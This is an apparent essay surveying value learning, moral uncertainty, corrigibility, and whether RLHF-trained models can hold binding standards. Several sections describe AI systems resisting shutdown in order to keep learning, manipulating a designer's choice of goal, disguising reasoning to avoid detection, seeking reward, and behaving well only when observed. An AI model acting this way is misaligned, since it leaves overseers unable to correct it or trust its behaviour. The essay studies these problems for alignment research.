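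Then its designer drops the stamp album in the bin and pins one of the poems to the wall. The learner thinks there was a 10% chance of this if stamps are worth pursuing and a 60% chance if poems are. By Bayes's rule, its credence in stamps falls to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.2

| Credence in stamps | Score for collecting | Score for writing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 61.2 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 22.4 | 65 |

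The learner stops collecting and starts to write.

A credence of 0.6 is different from a preference with a weight of 0.6. A second program that simply values both things, with a weight of 0.6 on stamps and 0.4 on poems, would at first give both plans the same scores as the learner does. But the two programs would respond differently if the designer offered to reveal, before the year begins, which goal is worth pursuing. For the learner, there is a 0.6 probability that the answer is "stamps", in which case it would score 100, and a 0.4 probability that it is "poems", in which case it would score 80. That makes 92 on average instead of 61.2, so the learner would give up as many as 30.8 points for the answer. The second program would give up nothing, because the answer wouldn't change how much it values either thing.

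The two programs differ only if the learner can find out more about which utility function is right. In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent for which the right one of two utility functions depends on how a coin landed inside a sealed box that was then destroyed. If the agent thinks it can never learn the result, it will act as if it had a single fixed utility function that averages the two.

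Wishes can also grow without any evidence. Each dose may strengthen the addict's craving without teaching him anything about the drug's worth. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* similarly distinguishes "learning", in which a system's behaviour adapts, from "learning about", in which a reasoner updates its picture of the world. A value learner learns about its goals, so unlike a table of utilities, it can represent that a goal it pursued for years was probably not worth pursuing.

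### How many poems is a stamp worth?

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, which does no harm as long as the agent has only one function. But suppose the learner's credence in stamps is still 0.2 and we now count ten points for each stamp. Collecting scores 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 3 = 202.4, and writing scores 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74. The learner goes back to collecting, although it has learned nothing new about stamps. To prevent this, someone has to put both functions on a common scale, and neither function contains the information needed to do that.

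Philosophers have the same problem with moral theories. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows the facts, but not how strong her duties to distant strangers are. The book's default advice is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. This is the same weighted sum the learner uses, so the theories need a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues look for other rules when the theories lack one, for instance because a theory only ranks options from best to worst.

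The simplest rule is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true. *Moral uncertainty*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this "my favorite theory". The rule needs no common unit for comparing theories, but it ignores how much is at stake. Under it, Alice eats out if she is 51% confident that she may, however many children the nets would protect. The rule also depends on how we divide up the theories. A learner with a credence of 0.6 in poems and 0.4 in stamps should write poems. But if we split the poetry hypothesis into rhymed and unrhymed poems, with 0.3 each, stamps become the most likely hypothesis, and the rule favours them instead.

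*Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, a chapter of the book by MacAskill and colleagues, defends variance voting. This method rescales the theories so that each one's scores have the same spread across the available options, then weights them by credence. Suppose the learner could also divide its year between the two activities to get 70 stamps and 60 poems. For each function, we subtract the three plans' average score from each plan's score, then divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their average.

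| Plan | Stamps, rescaled | Poems, rescaled | Total with credence 0.6 in stamps | Total with credence 0.2 in stamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | 1.05 | −1.37 | 0.08 | −0.89 |
| Write | −1.35 | 0.99 | −0.41 | 0.52 |
| Divide the year | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The learner divides its year when its credence in stamps is 0.6 and writes when that credence is 0.2. Counting ten points for each stamp would not change either choice, because the rescaling cancels the factor of ten.

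Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) applied these ideas to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They tested them in small grid worlds based on trolley problems, in which an agent may have to harm one person to save several. They want a theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on its scale. In one of their methods, Nash voting, each theory is represented by a sub-agent with a fixed number of votes. But a sub-agent may put all its votes on its favourite action, so a compromise such as dividing the year can lose even if it is fairly good under every theory.

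Variance voting avoids this, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the learner has a credence of 0.4 in stamps and only the two original plans to choose from, so it writes poems. If we add a plan that destroys 1,000 poems and yields 5 stamps, the learner collects stamps instead. The new plan scores so badly under the poetry function that, after rescaling, the difference between 3 and 80 poems hardly counts. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that no method is free of such faults. By Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, any voting system that doesn't use chance and isn't a dictatorship must sometimes let irrelevant options matter or choose an option that every voter likes less than another.

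A common unit wouldn't remove every difficulty either. Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that a theory with a tiny probability can dominate the weighted sum if it assigns high enough stakes. If the learner gave a credence of one in a million to a theory that values each stamp at a billion points, it would favour stamps again. Rescaling is one of the replies Baker examines.

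These methods specify how an agent should act on its credences but give little guidance on where it should get them. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, the designer fixes the credences, so the agents can't discover that a theory is wrong. Ecoffet and Lehman leave that to future research.

### People as evidence

Many proposals let the agent learn from people what is worth pursuing. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a robot with a plan and an off switch. The robot can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to press the switch.

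Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to its plan being worth 10 and a 40% probability to its being worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits for a person to decide, and she knows which case is true, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she allows a good plan and stops a bad one. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 if e is below 0.4. A robot that assigned a 100% probability to its plan being worth 10 would gain nothing by waiting.

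*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that an agent's deference depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the person's. Either kind of confidence can be misplaced. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's warning that an agent with wrong initial beliefs about people's rationality or values may resist correction, even in a framework meant to prevent this.

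If its beliefs are about right, the robot, unlike the stamp counter, treats a person's objection as evidence that its plan may not be worth carrying out. But this is easy in the model, since the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information about its objective, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the agent has finished learning

*Problem of fully updated deference* describes an agent that can also learn by watching people. Suppose an AI system considers three utility functions equally likely and believes that people know which is right. It would score 100 by pursuing the right one and 0 by pursuing a wrong one. If it let people shut it down and act on their own, they would score 70. Guessing has an expected score of about 33, so allowing shutdown is better than guessing. But the system could also avoid shutdown, watch people until it is 90% sure which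 function is right, and then pursue that one, for an expected score of 90. It therefore resists shutdown now, and once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer to people.

A designer who tries to keep the system uncertain by making people's behaviour uninformative gives it no reason to think that people are pursuing the right function, and so no reason to leave things to them. If people instead act in ways that are fairly good under all three functions, the system could probably find something better under all three. If nothing could ever show which function is right, the system acts on a fixed average of the three, like the agent with the coin in the sealed box.

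The argument is not an objection to learning itself, because a system that learns by a rule that leads to the truth about what is worth pursuing can safely stop deferring when it has finished. *Problem of fully updated deference* accepts this, but denies that anyone knows how to write such a rule. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI system that is supposed to satisfy human preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Although the system is unsure which colour people prefer, it has no doubt that it should make paperclips.

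A value learner can therefore discover that any goal on its list is mistaken, but not that the list itself is mistaken. If setting broken bones isn't on the list, the learner gives that goal a credence of 0, and Bayes's rule will keep it at 0 because 0 times anything is 0. A designer could include every utility function that a computer can calculate, but the learner would still need initial credences for them and a rule for what counts as evidence.

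In our example, the rule was that the designer's approval is a sign of worth. If he laughed whenever children were frightened, the learner would become more confident that frightening children was worth pursuing. The designer could add the hypothesis that his laughter is sometimes a bad guide, but then the learner would need another rule for telling when it is. This resembles the regress that Watson found in second-order desires, and it ends where the designer stops adding rules. A learner would also normally resist a change to its final rule, for the same reason the stamp counter refused to give up stamps.

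Some rules even give the agent an incentive to interfere with the evidence, a problem Armstrong (2015) investigates in *Motivated Value Selection*. Suppose the right goal is whichever one the designer names on Friday. If he is only reporting an existing fact, the learner gains nothing by misleading him. But if his naming a goal makes it right, the learner can score 100 instead of 80 if he says "stamps", so it has an incentive to influence his choice, for example by hiding his poetry books. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such incentive.

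### A goal that accepts any correction

Another approach leaves the agent certain of its goal but removes its reasons to resist having that goal changed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) offers a way to do this for almost any goal. Its example is an agent that must cross a grid to reach a target. One tile on the way may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. An ordinary agent takes the direct route and refuses the request. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent makes a detour to press the button. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, it goes out of its way to trigger the request.

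Hudson first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that a detour to the button would only waste time. For each action, the agent then predicts how well it would do by its original goal if it refused all updates. It receives this predicted value as its reward straight away, whether it refuses or not, plus a small bonus δ (delta) for accepting:

reward = predicted value of the action if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts them

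The agent cares only about this immediate reward. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses and 5 if it accepts, since it may have to shut down before it arrives, while the detour is worth 8 either way. With a bonus of 0.1, the rewards are:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuses | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accepts | 5 | 10.1 |
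| Detour to the button, refuses | 8 | 8 |
| Detour to the button, accepts | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent takes the direct route and accepts the request. Hudson proves that the method works for every goal that doesn't place value on which goal the agent has. Until a request arrives, the agent does as well by its original goal as it would without the method, provided its actions have the same effects whichever goal it has. The method also worked in his grid worlds. In a test with language models, instructions based on it sharply reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown. One weakness is that the agent has no reason to avoid an action that blocks updates without setting back its current goal, so designers have to make sure that blocking always sets that goal back.

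This is an advantage over the off-switch game for anyone who wants to correct an AI system, because the agent doesn't have to be trying to satisfy people. But the agent doesn't assess the new goal. It would accept the goal of frightening children as readily as the goal of comforting them, if the goal came through the official channel. It is like a witness who will take any pill her doctor prescribes, including one that stops her minding cowardice, so that whether the change is an improvement depends entirely on the doctor.

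### An agent that reasons its way to values

The "free agents" proposal leaves the judgement to the agent itself. The designer gives a free agent an initial evaluation of states of the world. Besides ordinary actions, the agent can perform mental ones, such as recalling, comparing and combining information in a workspace. It learns to use these because they help it reach states it values. But its reasoning can also change the evaluation, as when someone loses her religious faith and stops valuing prayer. The hope is that such an agent would arrive at its own understanding of good and bad instead of acting on its designer's.

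The proposal is an outline without a working program, and it leaves open which conclusions should change the evaluation and by how much. Any definite answer looks like one more rule from the designer. A sceptic can also doubt that agents with different starting points would reach similar values. For example, a person without sympathy may study ethics carefully and use it to manipulate people. The proposal is for researchers to test this by building such agents with different starting points and seeing whether their values converge. Convergence would be interesting, but it wouldn't prove that the values were good, since the agents might share a mistake in their reasoning.

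Free agents have a better defence against the charge that they only follow their first evaluation indirectly. An agent could learn to reason because reasoning is rewarded, and then apply a standard other than reward. A girl may likewise learn arithmetic because her teacher praises correct answers, but she doesn't check a sum by asking whether it will earn praise. The defence depends on whether reward continues to shape the agent's reasoning. If it does, a train of thought that leads the agent to give up a rewarding goal will tend to die out.

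### Has the agent changed its standard?

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, provides a classification that helps to separate these designs. He distinguishes the rules by which a system acts, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criterion by which it selects or judges the changes. This gives four regimes:

| Regime | What changes | Koch's example |
|---|---|---|
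| Fixed | Nothing in the system's organisation | A machine that follows a fixed table |
| Local | A low-level rule | A network adjusting its connections, if the training program counts as part of the system |
| Structural | A higher-level rule or a mechanism of change | A system that searches for a better design for itself |
| Evaluative | The criterion that judged earlier changes | No uncontroversial artificial example |

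In each regime, the change can be blind, or the system can cause it partly by representing what it is changing. A system revises its criterion only if it changes the standard it used to judge earlier changes. If a deeper standard stays the same and selects the new one, the system has only applied the deeper standard. The value learner applies a deeper standard in this way when it turns from stamps to poems, because its initial credences and its rule for evidence stay the same. Hudson's agent doesn't modify itself at all, because its goal is changed from outside.

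Whether a system has revised its own objective depends on what we count as part of the system. Suppose we ask a language model which training objective would make its successor more ethical, and then train the successor on its answer. The model alone has changed nothing. The model, the engineers and the training program together may have revised their objective, but only if the engineers would have accepted an answer they disliked. Otherwise, the engineers' approval remains the fixed criterion for choosing objectives.

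An agent can change its criterion without improving it. When the collector paid the stamp counter to become a poem counter, it replaced the function by which it had judged everything, so in Koch's terms the change was evaluative. Yet it made the change to get more stamps. Koch calls this difficulty an "evaluative lock". The agent must approve the new criterion either by the old one or by some other criterion, and then we have to ask how it approved that one.

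### Do people escape?

People can't question all their standards at once either. When the witness gave up her old idea of loyalty, she judged it by whether her colleagues could rely on her word. Koch argues that every definite judgement needs some criterion that stays fixed while it is being made. But the same criterion can be questioned later, and he thinks people probably have several criteria that sometimes conflict. The witness may judge loyalty by honesty in March, then begin to judge honesty by kindness in June after she watches a truthful colleague humiliate a frightened clerk. No single standard has to stay fixed throughout, whereas the value learner uses the same rule for evidence every time.

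Someone could object that people have such a rule too, in the way their brains learn. Koch discusses a similar claim, that living things minimise "free energy" (roughly, the surprise they can expect), and asks whether this describes how they are organised, an aim they have, or a tool for modelling them. The same question is a good reply to the objection. A law that describes how the witness's standards change needn't be a standard by which she judges anything, whereas the value learner calculates every credence from its rule.

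The evidence that people revise their deepest standards is weaker than introspection suggests. Koch mentions therapy for people who believe that worrying protects them. Giving up this belief changes how they manage their thoughts, but it changes a criterion only if they had been using the belief to judge other changes. He also cites experiments by Johansson and colleagues in which people explained and defended choices they hadn't made. The witness's account of her change of mind could be mistaken in the same way. Koch concludes that no known case clearly shows a person or artificial agent knowingly revising an ultimate criterion.

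Having several standards does not guarantee that they will correct one another either. A man brought up to value honour, courage and family loyalty may find that all three require revenge on his neighbour. He can judge each value by the other two and approve of it every time. He might still change his mind when he meets the neighbour's children, if pity is also among his values. Engineers could give an artificial agent several standards and let it revise each by the others. The agent would then have no fixed highest rule, but its ability to reject revenge would still depend on whether it had something like pity to start with.

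## Does optimisation rule out treating a standard as binding?

A man who gives up revenge out of pity may only rank it lower than before, so that a bad enough insult would change his mind. Or he may treat a standard as binding, which means he rules revenge out and stops asking what he would gain by it. Sarma argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) that no system that works entirely by optimisation can treat a standard as binding, and that this includes language models trained with human feedback, however capable they become. If this is right, such a model could rank revenge very low but could never rule it out.

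### Sarma's argument

Sarma compares a courtroom recording with a witness. Both can produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene", but the recording can only be accurate or inaccurate, while the witness has a duty to tell the truth, which she can keep or break. Sarma reserves the word "agent" for systems that norms can govern in this way and calls everything else an instrument. Her definition of "agent" is much narrower than the usual one in decision theory. She also distinguishes norms from rules. A ban on a particular phrase is a rule, while "assert nothing without enough evidence" is a norm, because it also covers cases that nobody listed beforehand.

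Her argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent must hold some standards as boundaries that no gain can outweigh. Sarma calls this incommensurability.
2. An agent must be able to stop when it detects a threat to such a boundary, even if going on has the highest expected value. She calls this apophatic responsiveness.
3. Optimisation puts all values on one scale, so every boundary has a price.
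4. An optimiser always outputs the option with the best score, so it never stops because going on would be wrong.
5. Language models trained with human feedback are optimisers through and through.
6. Therefore these models are not agents.

Suppose accuracy adds 100 to a system's score and pleasing the user normally adds 10. The system normally gives accurate answers, but it gives a false one if that would please the user enough to add 101.

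Sarma calls a system an optimiser "through and through" if maximising an objective determines every internal change and every output. A manager who maximises earnings is different, because she can stop when the next step would be fraud, even if she often fails to stop. Sarma considers several ways engineers might give an optimiser a boundary and rejects them all.

| Proposal | Why Sarma thinks it fails |
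|---|---|
| An infinite penalty for crossing the boundary | It is mathematically unstable, and the system is still only maximising |
| A filter that blocks certain outputs | It manages the system from outside and covers only the cases on its list |
| A lexicographic order with the boundary first | The point at which the system turns to its second value is the point at which the first becomes tradeable |
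| Constitutional training, in which an AI system rates answers by written principles | The ratings still reach the model as one score, so breaking a principle only lowers its expected reward |

### Must a binding standard be beyond price?

Sarma holds that a system which gives up a boundary under enough pressure never had one, "only high-weighted preferences". Taken literally, this implies that most people have no boundaries. The witness would lie to comfort a dying friend, but we wouldn't conclude that she isn't bound by a norm of honesty.

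A standard can be binding because it excludes certain considerations, even if others can override it. Someone who treats honesty as binding would lie out of kindness to a friend, but she doesn't count a free lunch as a reason to lie, however many she is offered. Jurors treat evidence similarly when a judge tells them to disregard a confession that the police obtained illegally. If they only gave it a low weight, enough confessions of the same kind would add up to a conviction, so they leave it out, though other evidence may still persuade them.

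This weaker condition is more plausible than Sarma's, and it is enough for her argument. It still conflicts with the sum of 100 and 101, in which enough of anything outweighs accuracy.

Her second condition, the ability to stop, is plausible too, but she adds that the alarm can't be the result of reasoning. She argues that a system that is working badly can't reliably infer that it is, and that a second monitor to check the first would need a third, and so on. So the alarm has to interrupt directly, as pain makes you pull your hand off a hot stove. She also mentions the watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its program freezes.

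But a direct alarm can fail as well. If the timer breaks, the computer stays frozen, and the regress has ended only because nobody checks the timer. A direct alarm also conflicts with Sarma's own account of norms, which have to cover unforeseen cases. Excessive heat is easy to detect, but the witness could see that her silence was cowardly only after considering what she feared and what else she could have done. The alarm won't recognise cowardice unless it involves that kind of thinking, and then Sarma's regress returns.

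Sarma could reply that some people recognise such things at a glance, as an experienced nurse sees that a patient is in trouble before she can say why. That is a good reply, but the nurse acquired this ability through training, so her example gives no reason to think that a trained network couldn't have it too.

### What an infinite penalty does under risk

Sarma doesn't explain why an infinite penalty is unstable, but we can see it from the expected utilities. If an option has a probability p of crossing the boundary and otherwise has a utility of u, then

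expected utility = (1 − p) × u + p × (−∞) = −∞ whenever p is above 0

Suppose the witness's utility function puts an infinite penalty on false statements under oath. Even if she testifies as carefully as she can, there is a 1% chance that her memory will mislead her about some detail, while perjury makes a false statement certain. Both options have an expected utility of −∞, so the function ranks careful testimony no higher than perjury. If silence carries no risk of a false statement, it ranks above both, however much depends on her evidence.

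The penalty therefore works only if the agent has a completely safe option that is also acceptable. It also causes a problem in training, where a program adjusts the policy by comparing scores. If two scores are both −∞, their difference is undefined, so the program can't use it to determine how to adjust the policy.

A lexicographic order avoids this by comparing the probabilities first, so careful testimony, with its 1% risk, ranks above perjury. Sarma objects that such an order contains a hidden exchange rate, because at some point the agent must stop pursuing the first value and turn to the second. But a strict lexicographic order has no such point, since the second value only breaks ties. As shown above, no finite weight reproduces its ranking of gambles.

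She is closer to the truth about versions that allow some slack, which engineers often need in practice. These agents can trade some honesty for comfort, but not at a fixed rate. With a slack of 5, an agent would give up 4 points of honesty for one unit of comfort or for a million, but it wouldn't give up 6 points for any amount.

Sarma likewise says that anyone who chooses from a Pareto frontier, the set of options in which one value can improve only if another gets worse, implicitly sets a rate for trading one value against another. But an agent could judge each option by its lowest-scoring value, as the max-min agent does, and that rule sets no fixed rate.

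Some methods of optimisation therefore do not put all values on one scale. Sarma could reasonably answer that language models are produced by methods that do.

### Removing an option before maximising

In a constrained decision process, the agent maximises one thing within limits set by another. The simplest version removes forbidden actions from those available in each state, and the agent picks the best of what remains. When cowardice lowered the witness's utility by 50 units, her employer's bonus was enough to make her keep quiet. If we remove keeping quiet out of fear from her options, she testifies however large the bonus is. The bonus still raises the utility of keeping her job, but it is no longer weighed against her cowardice.

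In another version, the designer limits the expected total of some unwanted quantity. Developers already train language models this way. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes training a model to maximise its score on some human preferences while constraints enforce others. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) explains that one such method, Safe RLHF, uses separate models to score helpfulness and harm.

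Suppose a model can answer truthfully for a reward of 2 or flatter the user with a falsehood for a reward of 5. With a fixed penalty of 4 for falsehoods, flattery scores 1 and the model tells the truth. If the reward for flattery rises to 50, flattery scores 46 and the model lies every time, as in Sarma's example. Now suppose the designer allows at most one false answer in a hundred. A common way to enforce this limit is to raise the penalty while the model exceeds it and lower the penalty while the model stays below it. The penalty settles near 3 when the reward for flattery is 5 and near 48 when it is 50, and the model keeps to the limit in both cases.

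Sarma is right that each adjustment in this method uses a single score. But she infers that the model can therefore break the limit whenever the reward outweighs the penalty, and that doesn't follow, because the method raises the penalty as far as it has to for the limit to hold. Her worry still applies within the limit, though. A model that may give one false answer in a hundred will give it where lying earns the most reward, so this kind of limit is more like an allowance for false answers than a ban on them.

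### Whose boundary is it?

Sarma could accept all this and still say that the boundary belongs to the designer. She makes this objection to GRACE, a design that Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues present in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026). A moral module first works out which types of action are permissible. A second module then picks the most effective permitted action, and a guard checks that the system stays within those limits. The paper's example is an AI therapist that must keep its patients' secrets but may have to disclose one if a patient is in danger of harming himself. A human adviser or a committee can tell the system that an act was wrong, why, and what it should have done. The moral module builds its theory of reasons from such cases.

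Sarma takes the need for a separate module as confirmation that the optimiser can't govern itself. That may be true of the optimising module, but it doesn't follow for the whole system. She explains human self-control by mechanisms in the front of the brain that override signals from deeper regions, and nobody concludes from this that the front of the brain manages a person from outside. She also grants that whether a part that doesn't optimise could count as the system's own alarm is an open question for each particular design, so she should have left it open for GRACE.

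The mathematics can't settle it either. Suppose silence isn't an option for the witness because the police have seized her copies of the documents and will read them out in court. Or suppose she could keep quiet but has decided not to consider it, so that, unlike in the first case, she holds the boundary herself. The same constrained decision process describes both situations, since it contains the list of options but not why one is missing.

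To find out whether a machine holds a boundary, we would have to test whether it keeps to the boundary if the guard breaks down and whether it can recognise new kinds of case to which the boundary applies. A module that merely picks the best permitted action might do badly on both tests and exploit any gap in the list of prohibitions. GRACE's moral module should do better with new cases because it works from reasons, but the adviser ultimately decides what those reasons are.

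### From the reward to the trained model

So far we have allowed Sarma to treat language models as optimisers. She bases this on how developers train them with human feedback. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Then people compare pairs of answers, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score. Finally, training adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores. Sarma concludes that the finished model always outputs the best-scoring answer. She adds that a larger model would be no different: "You cannot scale your way out of argmax." (Argmax is the operation of picking the option with the highest score.)

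But the finished model is a trained policy and normally runs without the reward model. It gives each possible continuation a probability, and the program that runs it usually draws one at random. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains that training also keeps these probabilities close to the ones the model had before. For the usual way of doing this, the ideal result is

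new probability = old probability × e^(reward/λ), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

A larger λ (lambda) keeps the model closer to its old probabilities, and even a perfectly trained model doesn't always give the highest-scoring answer. Suppose an accurate answer with a reward of 1 and a flattering answer with a reward of 2 were equally likely before training. With λ at 1, the trained model gives the flattering answer 73% of the time and the accurate one 27%.

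Sarma anticipates this. She rightly says that a model which draws a lower-scoring answer by chance has stopped through luck, not because going on would be wrong. But if the model doesn't simply pick the highest-scoring answer, we have to ask what it learned to do, and we can't learn that from the reward alone.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a policy but usually doesn't become its goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins as it does this, so the reward strengthens the processes that find rubbish and carry it to the bin. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward. It could seize the button, but it has never acted for the sake of the button. It can also foresee that pressing the button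 would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

Turner argues that training need not produce robots that want reward, even if it selects whatever gets the most reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it produced people who care about friends and food, and seldom about their genes.

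Some theorems show that a learning algorithm will arrive at the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the algorithm tries everything. If these theorems applied to people, Turner says, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a highly rewarding drug found there. People can avoid addiction by never trying the drug, and an artificial agent could avoid some rewards in the same way.

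Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that once a system understands its situation well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform a policy of completing the task, so training would favour the reward-seeking policy. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly. Lukas Finnveden added that with human ratings the two never match perfectly, because a model can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like. Steven Byrnes took a middle position. He thinks a trained agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward, since details of the training method can favour a policy that earns slightly less.

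Finnveden's point is the strongest of these for language models, because human raters make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Turner's argument is also narrower than its title suggests. In 2023 he limited it to methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning a model of the world to plan with, and said he hadn't analysed systems that start out as language models. But Christiano and Finnveden think only that training will often produce reward-seekers, which isn't enough to establish Sarma's claim that it can't produce anything else.

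Training can produce a disposition that is not a weighted part of the reward function, although Sarma says this is impossible by definition. For example, an engineer could train a small network to shut down a boiler above a certain temperature, whatever the heat is worth that day. The training would use a single number, the network's error on a set of examples, yet the price of heat might have no influence on the finished network's decision to shut down the boiler. The disposition is in the network, so the engineer could delete the reward function without changing that disposition.

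Her evidence that language models in particular don't hold firm boundaries is that users can often talk them into giving answers they normally refuse. She thinks the user's words make compliance score higher than refusal. The model may also have failed to recognise the request as harmful, as a careful clerk may accept a well-made forgery. Either way, these failures show that current models' boundaries are unreliable, but they don't show that an optimised system can't have any.

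### Are people optimisers too?

Sarma treats human beings as the one clear example of agents, so her argument requires that they are not purely optimisers, though some researchers think they may be. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* in May 2026, Sripada asks whether an agent with a reinforcement-learning architecture can be morally responsible for what it does.

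Suppose an agent's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent may take the grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if its expectations are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it takes the cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because learning means getting better at collecting the reward, and the reward function defines what counts as better. If we replace cheese with cruelty and grapes with kindness, the agent can't knowingly and competently be kind. Sripada concludes that it isn't truly responsible for its cruelty.

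He considers several possible solutions. A larger world with more options changes nothing, and randomness only makes the agent less predictable. A second reward function could select the first, but then the agent can't change the second. A designer could reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and give it the ability to work out what that is. But another agent might start with a reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require, and the same moral reasoning wouldn't motivate it.

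One reply is that agents with different rewards might converge on the right aims, just as people who start with different beliefs can converge on the truth as evidence comes in. Sripada answers that beliefs correspond to the agent's policy, which it learns from experience, rather than to its reward function. The reward function corresponds to the measure of accuracy by which we score beliefs, and no amount of evidence changes that measure.

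This argument is strong for agents that keep learning from a fixed reward, but weaker for a language model whose training has ended. Suppose such a model had come to care about grapes, although its reward was for cheese. Sripada would have to call every choice of grapes a mistake, but it would be a mistake only by the standard of the old reward function, which no longer influences the model. His last step is also disputable, since we often blame people who are knowingly cruel without first asking whether they could have had other aims.

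Sripada thinks it plausible that people have this architecture, but he calls it an open empirical question. His *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026) defends the view that the brain compares options on a common scale of value. Critics object that some actions bypass value, that different psychological systems don't share one currency, and that people's choices vary with context in ways a single scale doesn't explain. He replies partly by distinguishing a scale in the brain from the utility function an economist fits to people's choices. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, describes a widely held view that feelings of pleasantness and unpleasantness are the common currency, though only for intuitive decisions. Even if that view is right, the witness might decide in some other way when she thinks her situation through.

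On the other side, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the activity of many brain cells varies with how much a person values an option, but they argue that the brain may not represent value on a common scale. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, hold that people can compare options only with respect to a particular value, which depends on their goals and circumstances. For example, someone might compare two holidays for restfulness without having a scale that ranks them overall. If this is true of everyday choices, Sarma is right that people don't reduce everything to one number.

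*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers a version of the reinforcement-learning view that separates the reward signal from the goal. The sweet taste of a doughnut is evidence that it is worth having, but reading that it contains 600 calories can make a person want it less. A reward that someone produces artificially is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. On this view, people can recognise that some of their own rewards are misleading. But they still pursue a single quantity, which de Font-Reaulx calls basic value, and comfort and honesty would matter to the witness only through their effect on that quantity.

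If people do work like this, Sarma's argument proves too much, because it implies that the witness never ruled out cowardice and only gave it a large negative weight. We would then have to conclude either that she isn't an agent or that a system of this kind can hold a binding standard. The second conclusion is more plausible, because we are surer of her refusal than of any theory of how her brain produced it.

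Sarma replies that people aren't optimisers in her sense. Evolution selected their ancestors for reproductive success, but the mechanisms it built follow their own logic and don't calculate reproductive success at every step. One of them lets people override their impulses. This is a good defence of human agency, but it is also Turner's argument about reward. If selection for a single quantity could produce creatures that treat standards as binding, training on a single quantity might produce a model that does too. Sarma could answer that evolution built the right mechanisms and training doesn't, but she would have to look inside trained models to show this, and her claim would no longer be a matter of logic.

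She also says that outside observers can establish that a system lacks the capacity to stop, but can never establish that a system has it. When language models flatter people or confidently make things up, she takes this as a sign that they lack the capacity. The witness would fail that test too, since she has flattered her employer and once told a customer something she hadn't checked.

### What is left of the argument

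A weaker claim about language models still holds. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue that training can respond only to behaviour that somebody scores. For example, one email assistant might never forward private messages, while another forwards them only when it expects that nobody will check. If they behave alike whenever someone is scoring them, they get the same scores, so training can't favour the first over the second. Baum and colleagues conclude that a good record under observation can't show which assistant we have, though they don't claim that training always produces the second. They recommend designs that make violations impossible, rather than relying on the model not to choose them. They also cite evidence that reward-seeking increased in one model during training, which supports Christiano's side against Turner.

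Sarma's conclusion holds for a planner that always maximises one fixed utility function with finite values, and whose options nobody has restricted. Such a planner can't exclude a consideration that its function counts. It may still never break a given standard, because it will only do so if the gain is large enough. If accuracy is worth 100 and pleasing a user is worth 10, the planner will never give a false answer to please one person, and it could be accurate for years. But a false answer that pleases eleven people is worth 110, so the planner will give it.

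## Do language models trained with rewards assess their own goals?

A language model is a trained policy, so we can't infer what it now prefers, if anything, from the reward its developers used. Researchers have tried to find out by asking models to choose between outcomes and by watching what they do.

### Five hundred outcomes

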